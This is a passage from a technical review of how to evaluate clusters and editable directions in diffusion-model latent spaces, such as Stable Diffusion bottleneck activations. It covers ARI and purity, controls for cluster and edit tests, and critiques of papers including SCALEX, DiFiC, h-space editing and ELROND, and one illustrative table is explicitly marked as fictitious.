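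HDBSCAN can find clusters of any shape and can leave most of the data unassigned. It relies on differences in density, which are hard to detect in high dimensions, where even nearest neighbours are far apart. If the minimum cluster size is small, it can also label chance clumps in structureless data as clusters.

### Scoring clusters against labels

Suppose k-means divides 100 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs into two groups. The first has 80 cats and 30 dogs, and the second has 20 cats and 70 dogs. Purity is the share of pictures that belong to the majority class of their group, here (80 + 70)/200 = 0.75.

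This looks better than it is, because even two random groups would have a purity slightly above 0.5. Purity also rises with the number of groups. If the same pictures were divided into 100 random pairs, about half the pairs would be mixed, and the purity would again be about 0.75. With 200 groups of one picture each, the purity would be 1.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this by counting pairs of pictures. Of the 19,900 possible pairs, 9,900 have the same species and 10,000 are in the same group. The number that share both is

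$$\binom{80}{2}+\binom{30}{2}+\binom{20}{2}+\binom{70}{2}=6{,}200.$$

If the groups had nothing to do with species, one would expect 9,900 × 10,000/19,900, or about 4,975. The highest possible count is taken as the average of 9,900 and 10,000, which is 9,950. The index is the observed excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{6{,}200-4{,}975}{9{,}950-4{,}975}\approx0.25.$$

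Random groups would have an average ARI of 0, and a perfect match scores 1. The 100 random pairs would score about 0.

Although the score is weak, the association with species is very unlikely to be due to chance. Random groups of 110 and 90 would split the species this unevenly less than once in a hundred billion attempts. But the clusters may mainly reflect another property that is correlated with species. Suppose that 80 of the cats and 30 of the dogs were photographed indoors, and that the first group consists of exactly these 110 pictures. The ARI would then be 1 for the labels "indoors" and "outdoors". A score for a single set of labels can't reveal this, so it helps to score the same clusters against background, colour, position and prompt as well.

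### Prompts in the bottleneck

In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) develop their method from *Decoding Diffusion* further. Both papers record a bottleneck vector while the model processes a prompt, and treat the prompt as the vector's description. They use a latent consistency model, a modified version of Stable Diffusion that has learned to turn noise into a finished latent in one step, and keep only the activations from the first step. This avoids choosing among 50 denoising steps. Recording takes about 1.1 seconds per prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

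One of their tests compares a neutral prompt about a profession with versions that add "male" or "female". With $h_0$, $h_m$ and $h_f$ as the three bottleneck vectors and $d$ as the cosine distance, which compares only their directions, the measure is

$$\Delta=d(h_f,h_0)-d(h_m,h_0).$$

A positive value means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. Zeng and colleagues used ten prompts for each of ten professions. They then generated images from the neutral prompts and used CLIP to classify the people in them as men or women. Five of the professions:

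| Profession | Δ, SD 1.5 | Images of women, SD 1.5 | Δ, SDXL | Images of women, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% | 0.011 | 60% |
| Chef | 0.014 | 12% | 0.019 | 3% |
| Doctor | 0.017 | 45% | 0.037 | 23% |
| Engineer | 0.039 | 2% | 0.043 | 7% |
| Pilot | 0.047 | 2% | 0.092 | 0% |

Across all ten professions, the rank correlation between Δ and the share of women is −0.83 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.78 for SDXL, a larger successor. This is good evidence that the bottleneck vectors carry information about what the model will draw, because the images are a separate outcome. There are large exceptions, though. Chefs and doctors have similar values of Δ in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the model drew nearly four times as many women among the doctors as among the chefs.

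The result held under some changes in wording. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man" gave values of Δ that correlated at 0.92 with the originals. Replacing them with titles such as "Ms." and "Mr." lowered the correlation to 0.72, and in SDXL the correlation for titles was only 0.50. Zeng and colleagues suggest that titles are weaker signals of gender in captions. Four of the hundred supposedly neutral prompts contain "his" or "her", including a teacher with "her students" and a lawyer at "his desk".

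CLIP's labels matched human labels on 96% of 1,800 images, so the broad pattern is unlikely to come from its mistakes. The lowest percentages are less certain. All the figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 images per profession, and at a 4% error rate CLIP would mislabel two or three of them. Both papers report the same figures for that model, so the second paper supports the first only with its results for the new model and wordings.

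A similar test ranked descriptions of faces by the difference between their distances to "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". Either distance alone could mislead, because a description that produces a black-and-white picture may be far from both portraits for reasons unrelated to gender. A bald head with a beard was closer to the man by 0.20, and shoulder-length hair with soft curls was closer to the woman by 0.21. Both differences are over four times the largest difference for any profession in the same model.

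Zeng and colleagues ran 24,700 captions of food photographs through the model and clustered the full 81,920-number vectors with HDBSCAN. This produced more than a hundred clusters, which a chatbot named from their captions. The names included salads, pies, takeout boxes and pots of soup. One cluster contained food on square plates and another contained food on rectangular plates. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model gives a lot of weight to geometry, perhaps more than to ingredients. They also clustered 500,000 captions from LAION and found groups including weddings, phone cases and bathrooms.

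These clusters are weaker evidence than the gender test. With the starting noise fixed, each bottleneck vector depends only on the caption, not on the food photograph, so captions that mention square plates may cluster because they share those words. Clustering the same captions by their text embeddings would show how much the U-Net adds. Layout could also explain why the square plates cluster. Zeng and colleagues kept all 64 positions of the bottleneck, and a square plate reaches corners of the grid that a round one leaves empty, whatever food is on it. If the two clusters disappeared after pooling over positions, the distances would have reflected layout.

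The food data set also comes with 494 human-made categories. An ARI between the clusters and these categories would have shown whether ingredients or plates account for more of the clustering, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't compare the results with structureless data or with repeated clusterings.

### Birds, cars, dogs and flowers

One can also obtain bottleneck or other internal activations without captions, by adding noise to a real photograph and running the denoiser on it with an empty prompt. In *DiFiC*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and applied k-means to the activations from one block of the U-Net. They used the same noise for every photograph, at step 150 out of 1,000, where the noise is a little under half as large as the spread of the latents. Their test sets contain closely related classes, such as species of bird.

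They measured clustering accuracy by matching each group with one class so that as many images as possible agree. The column for random groups is a rough calculation for groups of equal size:

| Data | Classes | Test images | Random groups | Raw activations | DiFiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 5,794 | about 6% | 7.6% | 31.7% |
| Cars | 196 | 8,041 | about 5% | 9.1% | 47.2% |
| Dogs | 120 | 8,580 | about 5% | 5.4% | 17.2% |
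| Flowers | 102 | 6,149 | about 5% | 13.1% | 72.9% |

Random groups do better than one might expect, because there are only 29 images per bird species and the matching takes advantage of every coincidence. The raw activations are therefore barely better than chance on birds and dogs. Yang and colleagues also report normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing the group tells one about the class, on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations scored 0.34 on birds and 0.18 on dogs, while random groups of equal size would score about 0.38 and 0.18. (The groups from k-means are probably unequal, which changes the chance level. Shuffling their labels among the images would give the exact baseline.)

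DiFiC, the method of Yang and colleagues, shows that the diffusion model's activations contain information about the classes, although the distances between activations do not reflect it. DiFiC trains a small network to turn each photograph's activations into an artificial word, and inserts that word into a prompt such as "A photo of a ...". Training adjusts the network so that the denoiser, given the prompt, predicts the noise in the photograph as well as possible. This step alone raised clustering accuracy from 7.6% to 22.8% for birds and from 9.1% to 43.7% for cars. The small network receives only the activations, so the information about the classes must already have been in them. Yang and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the diffusion model itself cannot learn features that separate the classes.

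Two further steps produced the remaining gains. Restricting the training to the part of the picture that the U-Net's attention identifies as the main object raised accuracy on birds to 26.1%. Training a clustering network to group images with similar artificial words raised it to 31.7%. Both gains are consistent with backgrounds and other unrelated variation dominating the raw distances. However, the baseline covers only one block and one noise level, so other activations might have done better.

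### Purity among nearest neighbours

Measuring whether images of the same kind lie close together doesn't require clustering them. Yue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?*, average each latent over its positions, subtract the mean of all images, and scale the result to length 1. They then calculate how often an image's nearest neighbour has the same class. They do this for five random sets of 100 ImageNet classes. In each set, a randomly chosen neighbour would have the same class about 1% of the time.

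They used this measure to compare autoencoders trained with different additions to the usual loss, and trained a diffusion model on each one's latents:

| Added to the autoencoder's training | Neighbour purity | FID of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19 | 7.18 |
| Spatial structure | 0.26 | 2.74 |
| Local continuity | 0.24 | 2.53 |
| Semantic alignment | 0.39 | 2.63 |
| All three | 0.50 | 1.86 |

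Purity rises most when training explicitly aligns the latents with DINOv2 features, which already group similar images. This shows that a latent space can inherit such groups, but not that they arise on their own. Even the first autoencoder contains a frozen copy of DINOv2, so its purity of 0.19 is not the value for an ordinary VAE.

The table also suggests that purity is not a reliable measure of how well a latent space works, since local continuity gave a slightly better FID than semantic alignment despite much lower purity. Yue and colleagues call purity an empirical diagnostic and do not claim that higher purity causes better generation.

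Neighbour purity describes only the immediate surroundings of each image, despite the name "global semantic quality". If a class consisted of 50 pairs scattered across the latent space, its purity could be 1, yet no clustering method would group them together. Near-duplicates also raise the score. Two frames of the same video are likely to be nearest neighbours in almost any latent space, and even in raw pixel space, so they should not both be in the test set.

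Yue and colleagues cluster the 256 positions in a single picture's latent and use normalised mutual information to compare the groups with outlines of the objects drawn by people. The score rose from 0.18 with no additions to 0.35 with all three. Unlike neighbour purity, which tests whether one picture of a dog is near another, this score tests whether the latent separates the dog from the sofa within a picture.

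### Are there clusters at all?

K-means divides any data into k groups, so the first control is to run it on data that have no groups. One draws as many points as the real data have from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the real points after PCA, and repeats the whole procedure on them with the same settings. If the real groups aren't clearly tighter than those in a hundred such artificial sets, there is no reason to believe in the clusters. With HDBSCAN, one compares the number of clusters and the share of points assigned to them instead of tightness.

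Passing this control shows only that the data are not Gaussian. For example, latents of a single object sliding across the picture lie along a closed curve, which is not Gaussian but has no gaps. A useful further check is therefore whether the density dips somewhere along the line joining the centres of two groups, as it should if they are real clusters.

The dip has to appear in points that were not used to find the clusters. For example, suppose 200 points from a round Gaussian cloud in 1,280 dimensions, the size of a pooled bottleneck vector, are split at random into two groups of 100. The two averages will lie about 5 standard deviations apart because small differences add up over so many dimensions. Plotted along the line between the averages, these points form two humps that hardly overlap, but another 200 points from the same cloud form only one. A linear probe has the same problem.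 It can perfectly separate any two random groups of 200 such points, so only its accuracy on new points is informative.

Two-dimensional maps cannot replace these tests. t-SNE calculates how likely each point is to be another's neighbour, then arranges the points on a page so that the neighbours stay roughly the same. It penalises separating close neighbours much more than misplacing distant points, so the size of a gap on the page is a poor guide to distance in the latent space. UMAP pulls linked neighbours together and pushes other points apart. Both methods can make a continuous cloud of points look like separate clusters. Zeng and colleagues avoided most of this problem by clustering the original vectors and using t-SNE only for display. But they also see a hint of a cultural pattern in the model because Asian soups lie towards the top of their map and Western soups towards the bottom.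 That observation needs to be checked using distances between the original vectors.

Resampling tests whether the clusters depend on the particular images. The analyst clusters many random subsets, each with perhaps 80% of the data, and calculates the ARI between the results for the images they share. Low agreement is a reason to reject the clusters, but high agreement is less informative, because k-means will cut a long, structureless cloud in half at nearly the same place every time. Repeating the clustering with new starting noise, another layer and a different distance measure is also useful, since the choice of distance measure alone can change the groups.

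### Do the clusters have meaning?

Suppose we generate 100 images from each of 20 prompts, cluster their bottleneck activations, and find 20 groups that match the prompts perfectly. This may show only that information from the prompts reached the bottleneck. The choice of prompts created both the groups and the gaps between them. Prompts that blend descriptions, such as "a large cat that looks like a fox", might fill the gaps.

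A stricter test uses images that have no prompt. Researchers can keep the cluster centres fixed, assign unprompted images to them, and ask people to describe the images in each group. These images can be generated with an empty prompt, or they can be real photographs run through the denoiser without a caption. If photographs of square plates fall in the "square plate" cluster, the grouping no longer depends on the words. Finding the same clusters by clustering the unprompted images separately would be an even better result.

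Clusters may also match CLIP's labels simply because Stable Diffusion 1 encodes its prompts with CLIP. CLIP used in this way has to choose from the labels it is given, so if those are only "man" and "woman", it will assign one of them to a picture of an empty cockpit. Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which CLIP's representations favour large objects and common combinations over rare or finely distinguished concepts. CLIP's labels could therefore match clusters based on the main object but miss clusters based on species or a small detail. Human labels don't depend on CLIP, and neither do labels from an encoder trained without text, though such an encoder has its own biases.

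Cluster names also need testing. A chatbot asked what a list of captions has in common will usually find something, even if the list is random. One can test a name by showing it to people who have not seen the clusters and asking them to pick out the cluster's members from a mix of new images from inside and outside it. The same test with names given to random groups of the same size provides a baseline. If people do no better with the names of real clusters, those names do not describe the clusters.

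Finally, the labels used for the test should not be used to choose the settings. Trying six layers, ten noise levels and ten values of k gives 600 clusterings, and the best of these will match almost any labels better than chance. One can choose the settings on half of the images, then assign each remaining image to the nearest existing centre and report the ARI on that second half. Even a high score there shows only that the groups correspond to something people recognise. Testing whether the model relies on them requires moving latents from one cluster to another.

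## Testing what a latent direction does to the image

If a cluster matches people's labels, or a linear probe can predict them, the latent contains information about the picture, but the rest of the model may not use it.

Suppose two bottleneck channels both encode how widely a person is smiling. The later layers use only the first channel, which has a random error with a variance of 1. The second channel has an error variance of 0.01. The most accurate linear probe weights each channel by one over its error variance, so it gives the second channel 100 times the weight of the first. The probe predicts smiles very well, but a step of length 1 along its weights changes the first channel by only about 0.01, so the face looks the same.

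An intervention changes the latent, runs the rest of the model from the same starting noise, and compares the two pictures. Let $h$ be the latent, $v$ a direction of length 1, λ the strength of the change, $G$ the rest of the computation, and $a$ a measure of some attribute of the picture. The effect is then

$$\text{effect}(\lambda)=\text{average over seeds of }\;a\big(G(h+\lambda v)\big)-a\big(G(h)\big).$$

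Interventions can mislead too. A large change may give the latent a value it never has in normal generation, where the response may have little to do with how the model makes ordinary pictures. If the picture doesn't change, the later layers may still have received the original information by another route.

### Editing the bottleneck

The name h-space comes from Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*. They edited pictures by changing bottleneck activations during deterministic sampling, in which each step has the form

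$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t+D_t.$$

Here $P_t$ is the current estimate of the clean image, $\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}$ is the factor by which the model shrinks clean images at the next step, and $D_t$ is the noise that the sampler puts back. The sampler computes both terms from the denoiser's noise prediction. Kwon and colleagues add an offset $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck when computing $P_t$ but leave $D_t$ unchanged, so each step runs the denoiser twice.

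They argue that an offset in both terms would almost cancel, because the change in the predicted noise would enter $x_{t-1}$ with only a tiny coefficient. This is correct for a single step, but in ordinary sampling the noise prediction itself enters $x_{t-1}$ with the same tiny coefficient, and its effect builds up over many steps. Haas and colleagues changed both terms in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* and still obtained edits, though weaker ones. The version with two runs remains in use, for example in *GeoNaviDiff* (2026).

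To find the offsets, Kwon and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 images while keeping the image model frozen. Its loss was

$$1-\cos(\Delta I,\Delta T)$$

plus a penalty for changing the picture too much. ΔI is the change in the picture's CLIP features, and ΔT is the difference between the CLIP features of two phrases, such as "smiling face" and "face". The image models had no text input and generated faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms or painted portraits.

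An offset optimised to add a smile to one face also worked on others. Reducing it weakened the smile, and reversing it removed the smile, although training had not included negative strengths. Eighty people compared the results with those of DiffusionCLIP, an older method that retrains the whole model for each edit. Overall, they chose the bottleneck edits in 95% of comparisons for ordinary face attributes, 77% for churches, and 63% for unusual changes such as turning a face into a Neanderthal's. This shows that the method edits better than DiffusionCLIP, but both methods were designed to produce the requested change, so the study had no control for the direction itself.

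The claim that the models "already have" these directions is harder to establish, because CLIP guided the search. An optimiser that can adjust thousands of numbers at every step may find an offset that meets the CLIP objective in any layer that strongly affects the output. For example, one edit turned churches into factories, which were not in the training data. The best evidence for the claim is that the offsets transfer between images, whereas a shift that Kwon and colleagues optimised in the predicted noise distorted other faces.

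Haas and colleagues searched for directions without CLIP. They generated faces with a model trained on CelebA photographs, recorded the bottleneck activations at every denoising step, and applied PCA to each step separately. Moving along many of the leading components changed pose, gender or age. Moving the same distance in random directions made only small changes, and moving farther quickly degraded the pictures. Kwon and colleagues had found that random offsets three times as long as the smile offset still gave realistic faces. The two papers used different lengths and injected the change in different ways, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

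With labelled examples, one can also subtract the average bottleneck values of faces without glasses from those of faces with glasses. Such a direction often changes other attributes as well. To reduce this, Haas and colleagues removed from each direction $v_1$ its component along another direction $v_2$:

$$v_{1\perp2}=v_1-\frac{\langle v_1,v_2\rangle}{\|v_2\|^2}\,v_2.$$

They edited 100 random faces, repeated this ten times, and used CLIP to measure how much each attribute changed. The following values are the average changes in CLIP's scores before and after removing the components along the other four directions:

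| Direction | Target, before | Largest side effect, before | Target, after | Largest side effect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

The original glasses direction changed apparent age twice as much as it changed glasses. The projection helped in every row, but it increased the glasses direction's effect on hats from 0.14 to 0.36. Directions at right angles in the bottleneck can therefore still have overlapping effects on the picture, because the later layers are nonlinear. Some of the side effects may also come from CLIP, if it tends to give people with glasses a higher score for "an old person".

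Both groups also added directions together, a practice sometimes called concept algebra. If $v$ adds a smile and $w$ adds age, exact additivity requires

$$a(h+v+w)-a(h+v)-a(h+w)+a(h)=0$$

for every attribute $a$, where $a(h)$ is short for the attribute of the picture made from $h$. The pictures in both papers show combined edits that look right, which is weaker than this condition. It must fail for some combinations, since "curly hair" can't have its usual effect on someone whom another edit has made bald.

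Kwon and colleagues noted that their edits seldom changed the overall style. More recently, *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reported that pictures by different artists form well-separated clusters in the bottleneck at all four noise levels it examined. It also used the bottleneck to guide generation towards an artist's style. The clusters show that the bottleneck contains style information, but only the guided pictures can show whether changing that information changes the style.

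### Directions from a Jacobian

Park and colleagues look for changes to the partly denoised latent $x$ that have the greatest effect on the bottleneck $h$. If $J$ is the Jacobian of $h$ with respect to $x$, a small step $v$ changes the bottleneck by $Jv$. The squared length of that change is

$$\|Jv\|^2=v^\top J^\top Jv.$$

The unit vector that produces the largest change is the first right singular vector of $J$. Each later singular vector produces the largest change among directions at right angles to the earlier ones. Since the full matrix is too large to compute, Park and colleagues use the power method, which repeatedly multiplies trial vectors by $J$ and its transpose. They keep the leading directions, for example the first 50.

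Simply adding $v$ to the latent sometimes gave noisy pictures, so they used the network's response to $v$ instead:

$$\tilde x=x+\gamma\,[\hat\varepsilon(x+v)-\hat\varepsilon(x)],$$

where γ sets the strength and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the noise prediction. They make this change at a single step and then let sampling continue. The edit therefore includes structure that the denoiser adds, and a random control vector should go through the same formula.

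A Jacobian direction nearly always changes the bottleneck more than a random direction of equal length. Suppose 50 directions in a latent of 16,384 numbers have equal singular values and all the others have no effect. A random step then changes the bottleneck about 1/18 as much as an equally long step along one of the 50. Comparing Jacobian directions with random ones therefore confirms that the method found sensitive directions, which it does by construction. Showing that they have a stable meaning also requires comparing them with random mixtures of the 50 directions, scaled to change the picture by the same amount.

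These directions were more alike between samples in some settings than in others. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, compared the leading directions at 100 starting noises and found that they matched better than random directions would, so they could average matching directions into global ones. They warn against averaging at later steps, where the singular values become flatter and no small group of directions dominates. In the later work, local directions at different steps were similar for models trained on faces or flowers but not for one trained on ImageNet, whose pictures are much more varied.

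In Stable Diffusion, the prompt also affects the Jacobian. When Park and colleagues computed the directions with the prompt "Lion", the top three all made the picture more lion-like. Directions computed with an empty prompt still produced visible edits. Similar prompts gave similar sets of directions, and the prompt's influence weakened as denoising progressed.

Haas and colleagues used a different Jacobian, from the bottleneck to the noise prediction. The resulting edits, such as closing the eyes or raising the eyebrows, were more local than those from PCA. They could also restrict the search to part of the picture by setting the predicted noise elsewhere to zero. The directions differed between steps, and applying each one at all steps gave a separate candidate edit. With 5 directions per step and 50 steps, there would be 250 candidates, so a few that look meaningful are weak evidence unless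 one also reports how many don't.

### Taking the latent itself apart

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition*, use no Jacobian. They treat each channel of a latent, such as a 64 × 64 grid, as a matrix $X$ and decompose it:

$$X=\sum_i s_i\,u_iv_i^\top.$$

Each term is a pattern down the rows multiplied by a pattern across the columns. A horizontal stripe needs only one term, while a diagonal line one position wide needs all 64. The components therefore depend on how things line up with the edges of the picture, so a single component is unlikely to correspond to an object that can appear at any angle.

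In face models without text input, slightly lowering the largest singular values changed gender and age at noisier steps, and makeup and face shape at less noisy steps. Wang and colleagues found a similar order in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Lowering the singular values also changes the latent's contrast and noise level, so a useful control would make an equally large change to random patterns of the same kind.

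Wang and colleagues also report that in Stable Diffusion it is difficult to predict which singular vectors control which attributes. To add a chosen attribute, they therefore generate a second latent from a prompt that names it, such as "A photo of a young male person". They combine half of the singular vectors from each latent, with weights set by a small network, and replace the original latent with the result at one step. Because "young" comes from the second prompt, a successful edit doesn't show that the original latent has a direction for youth. They also offer a proof that the combined vectors stay closer to the original than to the target, but it compares upper bounds on the two distances, which doesn't establish which is smaller.

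### Gradients in the text embedding

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, search the text embedding instead of the image arrays. They generate 10,000 pictures from one prompt, such as "A picture of a cat", and add noise to one of them. The model's prediction $f$ of the clean latent depends on the embedding $e$ of the word "cat". They then compute how the distance between $f$ and the latent $z_j$ of another picture changes with $e$:

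$$g=\nabla_e\|f-z_j\|^2=2J^\top(f-z_j).$$

Here $J$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to $e$. Multiplying by $J^\top$ removes any difference between the pictures that the word's embedding can't influence. They collect 10,000 of these gradients, reduce them to a set of directions, and edit an image by adding one direction, scaled by a strength λ, to the embedding.

Skierś and colleagues first tested the method on a small model that draws coloured shapes and takes a conditioning vector of 64 numbers. Squares varied in three known ways, triangles in four and circles in six. The method estimated three, four and eight dimensions respectively, and the recovered subspaces contained 94% to 97% of the true ones. To find out whether the two extra dimensions for circles were errors, the researchers moved the conditioning vector along them. The mean squared difference between pictures was six to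 nine times as large as for random directions at right angles to all eight. The trained model therefore responds to those two directions, although nothing in its training data corresponds to them.

On SDXL, the discovered directions changed pictures more than random directions of equal length did. The test covered five concepts, with 2,000 pairs of pictures for each, and used DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. The average distance was 0.22 to 0.29 for the discovered directions and 0.07 to 0.10 for the random ones. The random vectors were not at right angles to the discovered directions this time. In a faster version of SDXL, PCA kept 77 of 2,048 directions for "cat", and a random vector has about a fifth of its length in a subspace of that size, so some of its effect may come from the discovered directions.

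*ELROND* also tested for side effects. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, rated how much each aspect of a picture had changed on a scale from 1 to 5. For the PCA directions, the target attribute scored 4.76, while composition, background and style each scored between 1.8 and 1.9. Forty people found pictures made with *ELROND*'s directions more diverse and creative, and saw no clear loss of quality. These judgments show that the directions are useful for exploring what a model can draw, but testing whether a direction has a consistent meaning would require asking people what changed.

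For "monster", strengths (λ) below 10 hardly changed the variety of pictures. As λ increased further, variety rose steadily and the match to the prompt declined, with no sharp point at which the method broke down. Some directions had no visible effect, and others produced chaotic textures. At high strengths, changing one word's embedding could also alter another subject in the scene.

### Sparse autoencoders

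PCA describes every gradient with the same few dozen directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a long list of directions and describes each vector with only a few of them. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one number for each direction, keeps the largest $k$ numbers, and sets the others to zero. It then multiplies each direction by its number and adds the results. Training adjusts the list so that the sum is as close as possible to the original vector. Skierś and colleagues used $k=32$.

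The number of directions an SAE uses from its list depends on the list's length, so it isn't an estimate of dimension. When Skierś and colleagues lengthened the list from 2,048 to 65,536 directions, the number used for "monster" rose from 1,497 to 9,228. PCA kept 74 components for the same concept.

The SAE directions did work better than the PCA directions for one practical purpose, which was bringing pictures from faster, distilled versions of SDXL closer to those from the original model. The distilled versions produce less varied pictures. Skierś and colleagues added random combinations of three directions and measured the FID between the results and the original model's pictures. For dogs, it fell from 50.3 to 33.0 with PCA and to 25.1 with the SAE. For monsters, it fell from 104.0 to 99.6 with the SAE but rose to 107.5 with PCA.

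Other groups have trained SAEs on the internal activations of diffusion models, and Skierś and colleagues cite several that used the resulting features to steer generation. Naming such a feature from the pictures in which it is most active relies on the same kind of evidence as labelling a cluster. Testing the name requires changing the feature. Replacing the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction may itself change the picture, so the fair comparison is between an edited and an unedited reconstruction. Adding the feature's direction to the original activation avoids this problem.

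### Does the meaning come from CLIP?

Directions that work in a text-to-image model may get their meaning from the text encoder. Braunstein and colleagues give the strongest evidence for this in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*. They used people's ratings of 1,000 nouns on 229 attributes, such as "is it lightweight?" and "do you love it?". They prompted Stable Diffusion with each noun alone, using 50 seeds, and recorded the activations in CLIP's layers and the U-Net's bottleneck and output at every step. They trained linear probes to predict the ratings from these recordings, using some of the nouns for training and others for testing.

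Almost all the probes did better than chance, including 99.74% of those on the final latents. The error was lowest at the end of CLIP. Within the U-Net, the error was lower at the bottleneck than at the output at every step, and the bottleneck's error stayed nearly constant during denoising. Attributes of size, shape, colour or material were harder to predict than the rest, even in the arrays from which the model generates the image. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP determines the human-like meaning and that the diffusion process acts as a "visual decoder".

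However, the experiment's design favours CLIP. The ratings describe the noun, and the noun reaches the U-Net only through CLIP, so no later array can contain more information about it. CLIP also gives each noun a single fixed encoding, while the U-Net's arrays vary with the seed. Every picture of a bear has the same correct rating for danger, whether the bear is charging or asleep, so the probe has to treat that difference as noise. The error would therefore probably rise after CLIP in any text-to-image model, even one whose denoiser was itself richly organised.

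Text-free models provide a more direct answer. Haas and colleagues used a face model trained without captions, and their PCA search, which also used no text, found directions for pose, age and gender. (The edits by Kwon and colleagues are weaker evidence here, since CLIP guided the search.) A denoiser can evidently learn to organise visible variation from pictures alone. But CelebA faces all have roughly the same position and size, and Haas and colleagues found the components less interpretable in models trained on churches and bedrooms. Their results also don't cover attributes like "do you love it?", for which CLIP may well be the main source. Braunstein and colleagues name text-free models as a next step, which would require pictures with rated attributes.

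One can also separate the two sources within Stable Diffusion by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the seed. Suppose people label 1,000 images generated from the prompt "a photo of a cat" by which way the cat faces. CLIP's encoding of the prompt is identical for all of them, so a probe that predicts the label from the bottleneck must rely on information from the starting noise and the denoiser. Shifting the bottleneck along the difference between the two groups would test whether changing this information turns the cat around.

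### A test for a direction

The test should use images that were not used to find or choose the direction. Each edited image should be compared with an unedited one generated from the same starting noise and prompt. The test should also include prompts unlike those used to find the direction, to show how widely it works.

A random direction of equal length is the minimum control, but it is too easy to beat to be the only one. A second control should use random directions scaled to change the images as much as the tested direction does, measured for example by DreamSim distance. A third should use random mixtures of the other directions that the same method found, because these also have a strong effect. With twenty random directions of each kind, a tested direction that was no better than the controls would have a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first in each comparison.

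The direction should be tested at several strengths and in reverse, because one image at a well-chosen strength can hide that the effect appears only just before the image becomes incoherent. Large steps are a problem even in GANs. *Be Tangential to Manifold* notes that straight-line edits in GANs often work poorly because the data are unevenly distributed.

People who don't know which edit they are looking at should rate the target attribute, several other attributes, and whether the picture looks damaged. An automatic rating method can extend the test to more pictures once its ratings have been compared with theirs. CLIP can be erratic on single pictures. Skierś and colleagues moved text embeddings along 700 straight paths and found that the average cosine between consecutive steps in CLIP's image features was −0.47, which they interpret as strong curvature. The cosine would be close to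 1 on a smooth curve with small steps, and about −0.5 for points scattered independently. Their result therefore looks more like jitter than curvature, and averaging over many seeds would reduce the jitter.

The following results are fictitious. They show what such a test might find for a "glasses" direction in a model that generates portraits, with 200 new seeds in each row and averages over 20 directions for the three controls:

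| Edit | Wears glasses | Looks over 50 | Looks damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 20% | 3% |
| Glasses direction, strength −1 | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| Glasses direction, strength 0.5 | 27% | 28% | 3% |
| Glasses direction, strength 1 | 68% | 41% | 5% |
| Glasses direction, strength 2 | 81% | 63% | 34% |
| Random, same length as strength 1 | 6% | 21% | 3% |
| Random, same change in the picture | 9% | 24% | 29% |
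| Mixture of other directions, same change | 12% | 33% | 5% |
| Strength 1, age component removed | 61% | 23% | 5% |
| None, new prompts | 5% | 18% | 4% |
| Strength 1, new prompts | 33% | 30% | 6% |

At strength 1, the direction raises the share of portraits with glasses by 62 percentage points, far more than any control. It also makes people look older, but removing the age component eliminates most of this effect, so the edit doesn't require ageing. The share with glasses also falls from 68% to 61%, though with 200 pictures per row this difference could be due to chance. Increasing the strength to 2 adds glasses to few more portraits and damages a third of the pictures.

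On new prompts, the increase is 28 points instead of 62. Someone who tested only the original kind of prompt would greatly overestimate how well the direction works elsewhere. The average could also come from a mix of prompts where the direction works as well as before and prompts where it does nothing, so researchers should also publish the results for each prompt.

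## Which interpretability claims the geometry can support

People call a direction "glasses" because they see glasses in the edited portraits. They cannot get such names from measurements of the latents alone, because relabeling the latents can scramble the meaning of every axis without changing the measurements.

### Size and hue, mixed

Suppose a generator draws discs that differ only in size and hue. Its latent holds two numbers, $s$ for size and $h$ for hue, each an independent standard Gaussian. Someone replaces them with new numbers $a$ and $b$ in two steps. A rotation by 45° mixes size and hue in both axes, and a warp then twists the plane, turning points further the farther they lie from the centre. The new decoder undoes both steps before it draws:

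$$\begin{pmatrix}s\\h\end{pmatrix}=R\big(45^\circ(1+r^2)\big)\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix},\qquad r^2=a^2+b^2,$$

where $R(\theta)$ turns the plane by an angle θ. The new generator draws the same discs as the old one, equally often. But the effect of raising $a$ now depends on the starting point:

| Starting point $(a,b)$ | Change in size per unit of $a$ | Change in hue per unit of $a$ |
|---|---|---|
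| (0, 0) | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |
| (1, 0) | −1.57 | +1 |

A slider for $a$ would be a pure hue control for some discs and would mostly shrink others.

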